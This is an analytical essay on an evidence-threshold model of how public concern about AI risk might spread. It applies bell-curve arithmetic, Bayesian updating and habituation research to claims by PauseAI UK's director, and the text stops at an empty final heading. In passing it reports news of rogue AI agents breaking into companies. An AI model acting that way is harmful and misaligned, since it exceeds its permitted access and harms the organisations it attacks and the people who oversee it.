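# Movement growth as a distribution of thresholds for concern about AI risk

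## What does the model claim, and who proposed it?

The evidence-threshold model is a simple account of how public worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might spread. It assumes that people differ in how much evidence they need before a danger worries them. Some worry at the first hint, most wait for more, and a few need overwhelming evidence. As AI systems improve and signs of risk accumulate, more people become concerned. If the model is right, it could help campaigners judge how fast a movement against risky AI could grow and what would drive that growth.

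Joseph Miller, director of the campaign group PauseAI UK, proposed the model but did not name it. He stated it in three sentences of *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), a post dated 5 June 2026 that reviewed the group's work and appealed for funds. Miller was explaining to possible supporters why a small group expects to become a large one, and the post contains no measurements of how much evidence anybody needs to become concerned about AI risk.

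PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI, an international campaign that began in 2023. It wants a worldwide pause on the development of the most powerful AI systems, under an international agency that would decide when developers could safely continue. PauseAI says in *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it does not want Britain to stop alone while other countries race ahead, and that it would exempt narrow-purpose systems, such as those for medical diagnosis. Miller is a technical AI safety researcher and a doctoral student at Oxford, and according to PauseAI UK he has organised for the group since its first protest, in May 2023. He told the reporter Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that two people came to that protest.

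### A line moving across a bell curve

Miller describes the population as a bell curve, or normal distribution. Adult heights roughly follow this shape, with most people close to the average and the numbers falling off symmetrically on either side. Two numbers define the curve. The mean (μ) is its middle, and the standard deviation (σ) measures how widely people are spread around the mean. About 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two.

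In the model, people have different concern thresholds, defined as "the level of evidence that each person requires to become concerned" about superhuman AI, meaning AI more capable than any human. These thresholds follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle and fewer who are very easy or very hard to worry.

A line moves slowly across the field from left to right. Its position is the evidence level, E, which is how much evidence of the risk is publicly visible at that moment. Everyone the line has passed has seen enough to be concerned. Of the 10,000 people, the line has passed about 13 when it is three standard deviations below the mean, 228 at two below, 1,587 at one below, 5,000 at the mean, and 8,413 at one above. Equal steps of the line therefore add few people at the edges and many in the middle.

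Statisticians call the fraction behind the line a cumulative share. Here it is the concerned share, the part of the population whose threshold the evidence has already exceeded. In symbols,

concerned share = Φ((E − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the standard function that gives the share of a bell curve lying to the left of a point. The bracket only converts the line's position into a count of standard deviations from the mean.

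Miller's wording, "the fraction of the curve that has crossed the threshold of concern", is slightly different and suggests that the threshold stays fixed while people move across it. Both versions give the same share of concerned people as long as each new piece of evidence moves everyone by the same amount. If the same news alarms one group but not another, the distribution changes shape, and no single bell curve describes it for long.

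### Four claims in three sentences

The passage runs four claims together, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

The easiest of the model's claims to accept is that people differ in the evidence they need before they worry about AI risk. If they didn't, concern would not grow gradually, because the whole population would stay calm until a certain day and then become alarmed at once.

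The claim that these needs form a bell curve is much more specific. It implies one peak, symmetry around that peak, and very few people at either end. A country could instead have two camps, one easily alarmed and the other almost impossible to alarm. The chart would then have two humps, and the concerned share would climb, stall for a long time and climb again. Miller gives no reason for choosing the bell curve over such alternatives. It is a natural first guess, and he presents it only as a way of thinking about the population.

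The next claim is that improvements in AI themselves supply the evidence of danger. For this to happen, better systems have to produce signs of danger, and those signs have to reach the public. Either step can fail. A company may keep its most capable system internal, where few outsiders learn what it can do. A released system may also grow more capable and make fewer silly mistakes, so that its users come to trust it more just as specialists trust it less.

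Miller's boldest claim is that if AI capabilities continue to progress exponentially, the number of worried people "will also grow commensurately". Something grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, such as doubling every year. "Commensurately" could mean only that worry rises when capability rises, which follows almost at once from the other three claims. It could also mean that the number of worried people grows exponentially too, perhaps at a similar pace. Nothing so far establishes this stronger reading, which depends on how far each gain in capability moves the line and which part of the curve the line is crossing at the time.

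Miller seems to have the strong reading in mind, at least for the current part of the curve. The same post reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and in September 2026 he described the group's growth to Foot as "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". But he also told a reader who questioned the attendance figures that nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise. In the same exchange he preferred to measure the group's prospects by AI progress rather than by date, because he expects growth to depend on what AI can do. That expectation is the model's central idea, and it is easier to defend than the claim that growth is exponential.

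Miller himself says that concern does not automatically turn into well-coordinated action. He gives PauseAI UK the job of organising people and leaves most of the work of raising concern to AI progress. So even if the model is correct in every part, it predicts only how many people worry, not how many march, write letters or give money. In the discussion below *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, an essay on PauseAI's strategy, a co-founder of the Australian chapter recalls a first meeting with a politician's staff. The staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys at the time showed that about four fifths of the public were concerned about its negative effects. The co-founder found the claim hard to believe, and one office is weak evidence, but the lesson drawn was that people can be concerned about AI without contacting politicians.

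### How Miller came to expect growth

The bell curve was a late addition. In the spring of 2024, as PauseAI prepared protests in eight cities, Miller already expected the movement to become far larger, but he thought the growth would come in a sudden moment. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had been one such moment, when many people noticed at once that AI had become good. He argued that another would come when people realised AI was about to take their jobs, and that a small movement built beforehand would be the base on which a mass movement could form. He thought judging AI protests by their size at the time was as mistaken as judging the eventual impact of AI by the language models of the day.

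At the time, he also worried about delay. He expected AI to rise on the public's list of priorities once it had large effects on the economy, but he thought people respond too late to things that grow exponentially, so PauseAI's purpose was to bring the public's reaction forward. The 2026 model doesn't explicitly include delay. People react when AI advances past their thresholds. One could add delay by assuming that visible evidence lags behind real danger. Miller would probably say this, but it would make the link between capability and concern looser than the later post suggests.

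By early 2026 he was speaking of steady expansion. That February, at a march past the London offices of several AI companies that drew about 300 people at its peak, he told Transformer's reporter for *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that "this will be tiny compared to what comes next". The June post includes both the bell curve with its gradual rise and a scenario in which a serious but non-existential AI catastrophe makes millions of Britons aware of the threat and brings a million of them to a march in Westminster. In the picture of the field, the catastrophe moves the line a long way at once.

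Events that September looked to Miller like a jump of this kind. He told Foot that after three years of fairly steady growth, everything had changed within a week. The researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly warned that people in the field believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Miller said the message was suddenly getting through. Foot reports tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, and mentions news of rogue AI agents breaking into companies as another cause. The model allows for this because it doesn't require the line to move smoothly. But it also allows for steady growth, and it rules out very little until somebody specifies what moves the line and so when to expect growth or a jump.

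### Evidence, concern and influence

Evidence moves the line, but Miller does not say how to measure it. His other writing suggests what he would count. *The Story of AI Might Be This*, an essay he wrote in January (Miller, 2026), opens with a 14-year-old who took his own life after months of conversation with a chatbot. It then discusses companies that released powerful models before outside safety testers had examined them, and well-known AI scientists who think human extinction is possible. It also cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

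Hardly any of this measures capability. The chatbot case shows a failure to control an existing system, the missing tests concern companies' conduct, and the rest is expert testimony. Each could get better or worse in a given year regardless of how much AI improved. Coxon's warning is also testimony. It may well have been based on what AI systems had become able to do, but the public received it as one person's statement in a single week, and capability had not increased by a matching amount that week.

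The claim that thresholds form a bell curve is also unclear until the unit is specified, because the curve's shape depends on the scale. Suppose three people become concerned after one, two and three doublings of AI capability. Their thresholds are evenly spaced when counted in doublings, but in raw capability they are 2, 4 and 8 times the starting level, so the gaps widen. Likewise, a symmetrical bell curve on the doublings scale becomes a lopsided curve with a long right-hand tail on the raw scale.

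"Concern" is as loosely defined as "evidence". The model refers to worry about superhuman AI, but according to the same post, many people find job losses or autonomous weapons more motivating than extinction. The post treats all these concerns as points on one spectrum. Protesters' concerns do vary. At the February march, Transformer met picture-book illustrators who feared for their livelihoods, people troubled by data centres' water use, and a computing graduate who doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but disliked the pace of progress. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) quotes placards from a PauseAI UK march that call AI an extinction threat, and others that ask only that it not decide people's future. A director of PauseAI Australia estimates, in the discussion already mentioned, that about half of those who join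 are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

The growth that the model predicts depends on what counts as concern. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* asserts that by far most people already want AI to slow down. If wanting that counts as concern, the line passed the middle of the curve some time ago, and the concerned share cannot double again. If only people worried enough to march count, then 300 people in a country of nearly 70 million put the line about four and a half standard deviations short of the mean, with almost the entire population still ahead of it. Miller means neither extreme, as his distinction between concern and action makes clear, but he does not say where between them his meaning lies.

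In the field of 10,000, each person compares the evidence with a private requirement, regardless of what the others do. PauseAI, however, assumes in its practical advice that people influence one another. On its page about growth, it tells organisers that movements mostly grow through face-to-face, personal contact, and that courage inspires courage. Miller conceded in 2024 that protesting about AI still felt odd. That discomfort comes from what other people think, and would fade as more of them joined in.

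Some of this fits the model easily, because contact with others may affect who joins a group without affecting who worries in the first place. The June post's call for local groups to give talks persuading people that AI risk is important fits less easily, because it means worry can also spread from person to person. If a friend's alarm counts as evidence, each person the line passes moves it a little further to the right, so growth in the concerned share causes more growth. Miller's three sentences neither include nor exclude this effect.

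## How does rising evidence turn a bell curve into a growth curve?

If people do not influence one another, public evidence alone moves the line across the bell curve, and arithmetic gives the number of people it passes each year. The arithmetic is easiest when the line's position is measured in standard deviations from the mean, a number statisticians call z. In the formula for the concerned share, z is (E − μ) / σ, so the share is Φ(z). The value of z is negative while the line is below the mean.

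In a population of one million, about 32 people are concerned when the evidence reaches z = −4. The number rises to 1,350 at z = −3, 22,750 at z = −2, 158,700 at z = −1 and 500,000 at the mean. Each step adds the same amount of evidence, but the steps multiply the number of concerned people by about 43, 17, 7 and 3. Growth therefore slows in percentage terms, even though the number of people added rises from about 1,300 in the first step to 341,000 in the last.

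Economists worked with this model long before Miller applied it to AI. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, Young (2006) considers a new product that people gradually learn more about from outside sources. People differ in how sceptical they are, and each adopts the product when the information passes a personal threshold. This is Miller's model with adoption in place of concern, except that Young allows thresholds to follow any distribution.

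### Growth slows from the beginning

The growth rate depends on how fast the line moves. Let v be its speed in standard deviations a year. In a short time the line passes the people who stand just ahead of it, and the height of the bell curve at that point, φ(z), measures how densely they stand there. New people therefore become concerned at a rate of v × φ(z). Dividing this by the share already concerned gives the proportional growth rate:

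growth rate = v × φ(z) / Φ(z).

The small φ, which is easy to confuse with the capital Φ, equals e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that when z is −4 the number of concerned people doubles every seven months, the rough pace that Miller reported for protest attendance. A seven-month doubling time means a continuous growth rate of about 1.19 a year, which is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by seven twelfths. At z = −4 the ratio φ/Φ is 4.23, so the line must be moving at 1.19 / 4.23, or about 0.28 standard deviations a year. If it keeps to that speed, growth in a population of one million looks like this:

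| Position of the line (z) | People concerned | φ/Φ | Doubling time at that moment | People becoming concerned per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 32 | 4.23 | 7 months | 38 |
| −3 | 1,350 | 3.28 | 9 months | 1,250 |
| −2 | 22,750 | 2.37 | 12.5 months | 15,200 |
| −1 | 158,700 | 1.53 | 19 months | 68,000 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 0.80 | can no longer double | 112,000 |

The line takes about seven years to get from z = −4 to z = −2. If the number of concerned people had kept doubling every seven months throughout, it would have reached about 148,000, more than six times the 22,750 that the bell curve gives. Extending an exponential curve fitted to the first year or two will therefore overshoot badly, even if the model is right and the evidence keeps rising just as fast.

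By z = −3, the doubling time has already risen from seven months to nine because of the shape of the bell curve. The curve's height increases 33-fold between z = −4 and z = −3, but only 12-fold over the next standard deviation and between four- and fivefold over the one after that. The line keeps reaching denser parts of the curve, but the number of people already behind it grows proportionally faster, so each doubling takes longer. Slowing in an S-shaped growth curve is often attributed to a shrinking supply of new recruits, but that can't be the cause here, since more than 99.8% of the population is still unconcerned at z = −3.

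The slowdown does not depend on the numbers in the example. *Log-concave Probability and its Applications* (Bagnoli and Bergstrom, 2004) collects theorems about log-concave curves, which are curves whose logarithm bends downwards everywhere. The normal curve is log-concave because its logarithm is an upside-down parabola. One theorem shows that if the height of a distribution is log-concave, so is the area behind the line, which means that φ/Φ always falls as the line moves right. Another extends the result to a line that slows down. So if thresholds are normally distributed, the growth rate always falls when evidence arrives at a steady or declining pace.

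Growth stays exponential only if the evidence accelerates. To keep the doubling time at seven months, the line would have to speed up from 0.28 standard deviations a year at z = −4 to 0.36 at z = −3, 0.50 at z = −2 and almost 1.5 at the mean.

The same arithmetic applies to sudden shocks. If a week of alarming news moved the line half a standard deviation from z = −4, the number of concerned people would rise about sevenfold, from 32 to 233. The same shift from z = −1 would add 150,000 people but not quite double the number. A large percentage jump in a small movement may therefore need no more evidence than a modest one in a large movement.

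### What the left tail looks like

In the early years of a movement, everyone who has joined comes from the left tail, so its exact shape matters more than the rest of the curve. The logistic curve is a useful comparison. It is also a symmetrical bell with one peak, and on a chart most people would have trouble telling it from a normal curve, but its tails are thicker. With the same mean and standard deviation as before, a million people with logistic thresholds would become concerned as follows:

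| Position of the line (z) | Normal thresholds | Logistic thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 32 | 706 |
| −3 | 1,350 | 4,300 |
| −2 | 22,750 | 25,900 |
| −1 | 158,700 | 140,200 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The two columns differ by less than 15% from z = −2 upward, but at z = −4 the logistic curve has 22 times as many people as the normal curve. Under the logistic curve, the first two steps of evidence each multiply the number by about six, and the third by a little over five. Steady evidence therefore produces almost perfectly exponential growth until concern is fairly common. This fits the familiar idea that an S-curve begins as an exponential, which is false for the normal curve.

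Toxicologists have faced the same problem with poisons. People differ in the dose that makes them ill, and a committee of the US National Research Council proposed describing these threshold doses with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its formula for the share of people harmed is Φ again, with the logarithm of the dose in place of the evidence level. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, compared the committee's curve for its example chemical, sodium azide, with another standard curve, the gamma distribution. The two agreed fairly closely over most of the range that data can cover. But at the dose where the risk was 1 in 100,000 on the committee's curve, it was 1 in 100 on the gamma curve.

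More data of the usual kind would not show which curve is right. Crump and colleagues fitted three types of curve to 198 datasets on how human bodies absorb and process chemicals. The logarithmic bell curve fitted best in 38 of them, and the differences between the three were mostly very small.

The usual argument for a bell curve supports its middle much better than its ends. The argument is that bell curves arise wherever many small, independent influences add up, as they presumably do in a person's attitude to risk. Crump and colleagues tested this on cases with a known number of independent influences, and chose cases that favoured the bell curve. They found it accurate for roughly the middle 80% of people, but in one case with ten influences it gave a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true figure was 1 in 100,000.

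Opinion polls also include too few people from the low tail to measure it. If thresholds are normally distributed, a poll of 2,000 people will include on average fewer than three with thresholds below z = −3, and will almost never include anyone below z = −4. A poll could therefore show that about half the country is concerned without showing how concern spread among the first few thousand people.

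The count in the tail is also sensitive to small errors in the other numbers. If the average person needs a tenth of a standard deviation less evidence than assumed, 48 people in a million are concerned where the model predicted 32, which is half as many again. Once the evidence reaches the average person's assumed threshold, the same mistake changes the count by only 8%. The effect is gradual in this model, but not in models where people react to how many others have already joined. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) explains that in those models, a slight change in thresholds can determine whether nearly everyone joins or nobody does.

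### Does concern keep pace with capability?

The strong reading of Miller's claim that worry grows "commensurately" with AI is that the number of concerned people doubles whenever capability doubles. Whether that happens depends on how much evidence each gain in capability produces, and two simple assumptions about this lead to opposite results.

One assumption is that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of evidence. Progress from ten-minute tasks to twenty-minute ones then impresses the public as much as later progress from ten-day tasks to twenty-day ones. Evidence therefore rises with the logarithm of capability. If capability grows exponentially, evidence arrives at a steady rate, and the percentage growth rate of concern falls from the start. Concern can grow as fast as capability at only one point on the curve. For this to happen at z = −4, one standard deviation of thresholds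 must span about 6.1 doublings of capability. By z = −2, a further doubling of capability raises the number of concerned people by only 46%.

The other assumption is that evidence rises in proportion to capability itself, so each doubling brings twice as much new evidence as the one before. Suppose that zero capability lies five standard deviations below the mean, at z = −5, and that AI starts at z = −4. The first doubling takes the line to z = −3, the second to z = −1 and the third to z = 3. If capability doubled every seven months, concern would spread from almost no one to almost everyone in 21 months.

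So with normal thresholds, one assumption makes concern lag behind capability and the other makes it race ahead. A different threshold distribution would make the two keep pace. It is the log-logistic distribution with an exponent of 1, and its formula is short:

concerned share = C / (C + α).

The concerned share of the population is C/(C + α), where C is capability and α is the capability at which half the population is concerned. While C is tiny compared with α, the denominator barely changes, so doubling C nearly doubles the share. The ratio of concerned to unconcerned people is C/α, so it always doubles exactly when capability doubles. The share grows more slowly as unconcerned people become scarce, because its growth rate is capability's growth rate times the unconcerned share. Concern therefore grows 99% as fast as capability when 1% of people are concerned, and half as fast when half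 are.

With all three cases starting from 32 people in a million, the numbers concerned are:

| Doublings of capability | Normal thresholds, evidence rises with log of capability | Normal thresholds, evidence rises with capability | Log-logistic thresholds, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 63 | 1,350 | 63 |
| 2 | 120 | 158,700 | 127 |
| 3 | 226 | 998,700 | 253 |
| 6 | 1,280 | nearly everyone | 2,020 |
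| 12 | 21,100 | nearly everyone | 114,800 |
| 15 | 61,900 | nearly everyone | 509,300 |

For the first three doublings, nobody could use protest counts or membership lists to distinguish the first column from the last. After fifteen doublings, 6% of people in one country are worried, compared with half in the other.

The exponent matters as well as the shape, because in the general formula, C^β / (C^β + α^β), early concern grows β times as fast as capability. With β = 2, the number of concerned people at first quadruples each time capability doubles. This growth is still exponential and could loosely be called commensurate with capability, but the two curves soon diverge.

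Miller's picture can be consistent with this. On a scale that counts doublings of capability, the log-logistic distribution is the logistic bell from the earlier comparison, and an exponent of 1 gives it a standard deviation of about 2.6 doublings. If people's thresholds have that shape and spread, and if each doubling brings equal evidence, the strong reading holds until concern becomes common. But these requirements are exact, and the idea that most people are near the middle and few at the edges doesn't make them likely. Crump and colleagues note that some distributions closely match the logarithmic bell curve in the range that data can cover, yet make risk proportional to dose at low doses. This proportionality is the toxicological version of commensurate growth, and their data could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

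The assumptions about evidence are no more certain than those about thresholds. If people judge each AI system against the one before it, the more natural guess is that each doubling adds the same amount of evidence. But much of the evidence Miller cites does not measure capability.

### Many explanations for one curve

Suppose somebody had perfect monthly records of how many people were concerned about AI, and the number doubled every seven months, rising from 32 to 22,750 per million in about five and a half years. These records would be far better than the data any movement has, but they still wouldn't reveal the threshold distribution.

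Normally distributed thresholds would fit the records perfectly if the yearly rise in evidence had increased from 0.28 to 0.50 standard deviations. Logistic thresholds would also fit if evidence had risen at an almost constant speed, and evenly spread thresholds would fit if the level of evidence had doubled every seven months.

These explanations fit the same past growth but predict different futures. Suppose evidence stops accelerating and arrives at a constant rate from then on. Three years later, about 309,000 people in a million would be concerned if thresholds were normally distributed, 472,000 if they followed a logistic distribution, and 104,000 if they were evenly spread. Extending the seven-month doubling would instead give about 804,000.

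The problem is general. Take any growth curve p(t) that keeps rising, and any smooth threshold distribution F that covers the same range of shares. The evidence path

E(t) = F⁻¹(p(t))

then reproduces the growth curve exactly. The symbol F⁻¹ means F run backwards, so that it converts a share of the population into the evidence level that would produce it. For every month, one can work out where the line must have been to give the recorded number, and declare that it was there. Young concludes that the model "has no predictive power" without further knowledge of the thresholds and of whatever is driving people past them. A growth curve that looks exponential, or S-shaped, is therefore no evidence for a bell curve of thresholds. Nor would a slump in growth refute one, since a defender could always say that evidence had stalled.

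Young shows that if evidence rises at a constant rate and the threshold distribution is log-concave, the monthly number of new adopters never grows at an increasing percentage rate. In models where people copy one another, that rate increases in the early stages as long as thresholds become more common towards the middle. An increasing rate is therefore some reason to suspect social influence, but only if evidence has been rising steadily, because accelerating evidence can produce the same pattern.

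Young mistakenly includes the lognormal in his list of distributions that obey the rule. This matters for AI because a normal curve on the doublings scale becomes lognormal when the scale shows raw capability. Bagnoli and Bergstrom show that the height of the lognormal curve is not log-concave throughout, although the area behind the line is. If evidence rose steadily on the raw scale, the growth rate in the number of concerned people would therefore still fall, but Young's percentage could rise for part of the time without anyone copying anyone else.

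A better approach is to measure something other than the total. In *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, Karshenas and Stoneman tested whether British engineering firms bought computer-controlled machine tools at different times because they had different amounts to gain, or because knowledge of the tools spread from firm to firm. The first explanation corresponds to the evidence-threshold model, with a falling price in place of rising evidence. Total sales would have been consistent with either explanation, so they used records of individual firms, including their size and when they adopted, together with the cost of the technology. From these they estimated how each factor changed the chance that a firm that had not yet bought the tools would do so. They found strong evidence for both explanations.

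Their method depended on knowing the price. A similar study of worry about AI would have to measure the evidence people had seen independently of how worried they became. It would also have to follow the same people over several years and record when each became concerned and what each was like beforehand.

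## Why would people need different amounts of evidence, and do those amounts stay fixed?

Miller assumes that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry, but he doesn't say why. One simple reason, from probability theory, is that people start with different opinions about how likely a danger is, and those who think it unlikely need more evidence to become equally worried. Probability theory also provides a unit for measuring evidence, which is missing from Miller's three sentences.

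### From opinions to thresholds

Bayes' rule describes how a consistent person changes their mind when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 1,000 means one chance of disaster for every 1,000 chances of no disaster. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

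A person becomes concerned when the new odds are high enough to make concern worth its cost. Concern takes up time, spoils sleep and may look foolish later. Suppose that worrying about a real danger does ten times as much good as worrying about an imaginary one does harm. Concern then pays once the odds of disaster reach 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If these are the person's action odds, the condition for concern is

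prior odds × likelihood ratio ≥ action odds.

Someone with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and action odds of 1 to 10 therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100.

It is convenient to count evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A likelihood ratio of 100 is about 6.6 bits. Bits from independent pieces of evidence add up, although a second newspaper that repeats the first one's story adds nothing. On this scale,

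concern threshold = log₂(action odds) − log₂(prior odds).

For people whose action odds are all 1 to 10, the thresholds are:

| Prior odds of disaster | Likelihood ratio needed | Concern threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | none, already concerned | −1 bit |
| 1 to 20 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |

If the logarithms of people's prior odds are normally distributed and everybody has the same action odds, thresholds are normally distributed too. The formula subtracts each person's log prior odds from the same number, which reverses and shifts the bell curve without changing its width. With an average prior of 1 to 1,000 and a standard deviation of three bits, the average threshold is 6.6 bits. About one person in six needs less than 3.6 bits, and 1.3% are concerned before any evidence arrives.

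Action odds also vary from person to person. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster can have different thresholds because one has more to lose, or finds worrying about AI more embarrassing. If log action odds also follow a bell curve and are independent of priors, the thresholds still form a bell curve, but a wider one. For example, standard deviations of three and four bits combine to make five.

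There is some reason to expect a bell curve. The case for extinction by AI has several steps, including that developers will build superhuman systems and that they will fail to control them. A person who multiplies the probabilities of these steps is adding their logarithms, so the usual argument that sums tend toward a bell curve applies, though it is weak in the tails.

### How far apart are people's opinions?

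People's estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that in 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He contrasts this with the sceptic David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. If both had action odds of 1 to 10, Carlsmith would have needed slightly less than one bit of evidence to become concerned, and Thorstad almost 19.

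Very small probabilities may not correspond to any stable threshold. Thorstad later called his own figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. Carlsmith imagines someone who is made to give a probability that the next president will be a potato, and who says one in 10⁵⁰, then a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The two answers express the same attitude but differ by 33 bits. The high end of a threshold distribution may therefore consist largely of numbers that people made up on the spot.

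Climate surveys give a better idea of how opinions are distributed across a whole population. In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,068 American adults in April 2026 and found that 30% were extremely sure that global warming is happening and another 19% were very sure, while only about a tenth were extremely or very sure that it is not. Among the people who think it is happening, the largest group is extremely sure, at the end of the scale where a bell curve would have the fewest people.

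That doesn't rule out a bell curve in log odds. Suppose a population's log odds follow a bell curve centred on even odds, with a standard deviation of three bits. Asked for percentages, about 14.5% of these people would answer above 90% and another 14.5% below 10%, but fewer than 8% would answer between 45% and 55%. A chart of their answers would have a hump at each end, so an ordinary poll can make a single bell curve look like two opposed camps. Centring the curve on odds of 4 to 1 instead would put about 35% of answers above 90% and only 4% below 10%, a lopsided pattern more like the survey's.

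Certainty alone doesn't put people in order of concern either. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities sorted 2,164 Americans into six groups, from the Alarmed to the Dismissive, by their beliefs, behaviour and policy preferences. *Identifying Like-Minded Audiences for Global Warming Public Engagement Campaigns* reports that the Disengaged were much less certain than the Concerned that warming was occurring, yet rated their personal risk slightly higher. The simple derivation, which assumes equal action odds for everyone, can't produce that pattern.

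### Should people wait for the evidence?

If rising concern is as foreseeable as Miller thinks, people who expect it ought to wonder why they aren't concerned already. Carlsmith discusses this in his essay. He noticed that each time a company released a better AI system, many people became much more worried about extinction, even when they had expected AI to improve. He thought this was often a mistake, and that he had made it himself.

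Carlsmith's main example is GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever, and that you will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should then be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Carlsmith suspects that many people in this position would say something like 10%, because a machine that is still years away doesn't frighten them.

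Others might try the calculation but guess in advance that even a frighteningly clever GPT-6 would raise their probability of catastrophe only to 20%. The calculation would then give them 18% today. They might also agree that, if such a GPT-6 appeared, they would sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, since they expect to value it at $20 by then. When the model arrives and their probability is 50%, they have to sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

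Carlsmith noticed a similar inconsistency in his own thinking. His 5% estimate included a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, which implied that once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

Your present probability must equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one, so you should never give more than a 1 in x chance to your probability rising x-fold. The person who started at odds of 1 to 1,000 would become concerned only if their probability rose from about 0.1% to about 9%, a 91-fold increase. If consistent, that person must be almost 99% sure that they will never become concerned.

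So most people far ahead of Miller's line should expect it never to reach them, while Miller expects it to reach a great many. Both sides can follow Bayes' rule and still disagree this way. Miller thinks the danger is real, and a dangerous world will on average produce evidence of danger. A sceptic should expect mostly reassuring evidence. The forecast that AI progress will spread concern therefore relies either on the danger being real or on people failing to anticipate their own reactions.

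Carlsmith credits one exception to the researcher Katja Grace. You are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your estimated chance of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You expect to see no sign, which would raise your estimate to 10%. Your worry will probably increase even though you will probably survive.

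People who think that superhuman AI is likely but probably harmless are in a similar position. Each year of progress makes it less likely that superhuman AI will never arrive, so they can reasonably become more worried as AI improves. But the increase in the river example, from 8% to 10%, is only about a third of a bit. It would take a person with action odds of 1 to 10 across their threshold, which is about 9%. But if thresholds had a standard deviation of three bits, an increase of this size could cross the thresholds of at most about 5% of the population.

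Waiting can also be sensible when it does little harm and the evidence will come in time. A passenger who can still reach the bank after passing where the sign would be has little reason to jump out now. This justifies delaying action that has serious downsides, but it doesn't justify reporting a lower probability than one expects to hold later. This reason for waiting also fails if the danger gives no warning. Carlsmith thinks some AI risks may be like car accidents, where the chance seems low until a moment before the crash.

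Another reason not to worry in advance is that people may distrust their future selves. Somebody with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and should ignore this when buying the ticket. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. He also warns against keeping an old estimate for the sake of consistency, and thinks people should say "oops" and change it if it was simply wrong.

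If everyone followed Carlsmith's advice, they would take account of expected progress in AI as soon as they understood the trend, and a new system that continued the trend would worry few of them further. Their concern would change mostly in response to surprises. Carlsmith counts experts signing letters and quitting their jobs as surprises, so Jacob Coxon's warning might still move many people. In the evidence-threshold model, concern grows steadily with steady progress in AI only if people react to each improvement when they see it.

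### People get used to things

Carlsmith also noticed the opposite reaction. Some people expect a certain AI achievement to frighten them, then shrug when it happens because the world around them still feels ordinary. If this is common, the amount of evidence a person needs grows as the evidence arrives.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured this effect for the weather. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used the number of posts about the weather in each county and week to measure how remarkable people found it. Some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since the 1980s, so they could compare people new to an unusual temperature with people who had already lived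 through several years of it.

People commented more when a cold time of year was unusually cold, but this effect disappeared where the same cold had recurred for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially the most recent of those years. Interest in unusual heat faded even faster, though Moore and colleagues could estimate this less precisely.

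People stopped remarking on unpleasant temperatures but did not seem to suffer any less. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and unpleasant temperatures still made it worse after five to ten years of exposure. When the team applied the same shifting standard to a high-emissions scenario for the rest of the century, temperatures were only slightly above what people would by then consider normal, and in 26% of years they were below it.

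To add this to the evidence-threshold model, let B be the level of evidence that people have come to regard as normal. They respond to the excess over B, so

concerned share = Φ((E − B − μ) / σ).

In effect, the mean of the threshold distribution follows the line to the right. Suppose B averages past evidence with a mean age of four years, and evidence starts rising by 0.28 standard deviations a year when 32 people in a million are concerned. With fixed thresholds, half the population would be concerned after about 14 years. With the moving standard, the gap between E and B stops growing after about eight years, at 1.1 standard deviations, and the number of concerned people levels off near 2,000 in a million, although AI keeps improving as fast as before.

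Concern would then depend on how fast the evidence is rising. Concern could keep growing only if progress accelerated on whatever scale people use to judge it. If progress slowed, some people would stop being concerned, however capable AI had become.

Moore and colleagues say the connection between posting about the weather and worrying about climate change isn't straightforward. In a preliminary check, they found that belief in climate change was related to recent local temperatures measured against the shifting standard, even after allowing for longer-term warming. But they studied only average temperatures, and think people may get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily. By analogy, the public might get used to chatbots that improve every few months and still react strongly to an accident.

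### Concern can go backwards

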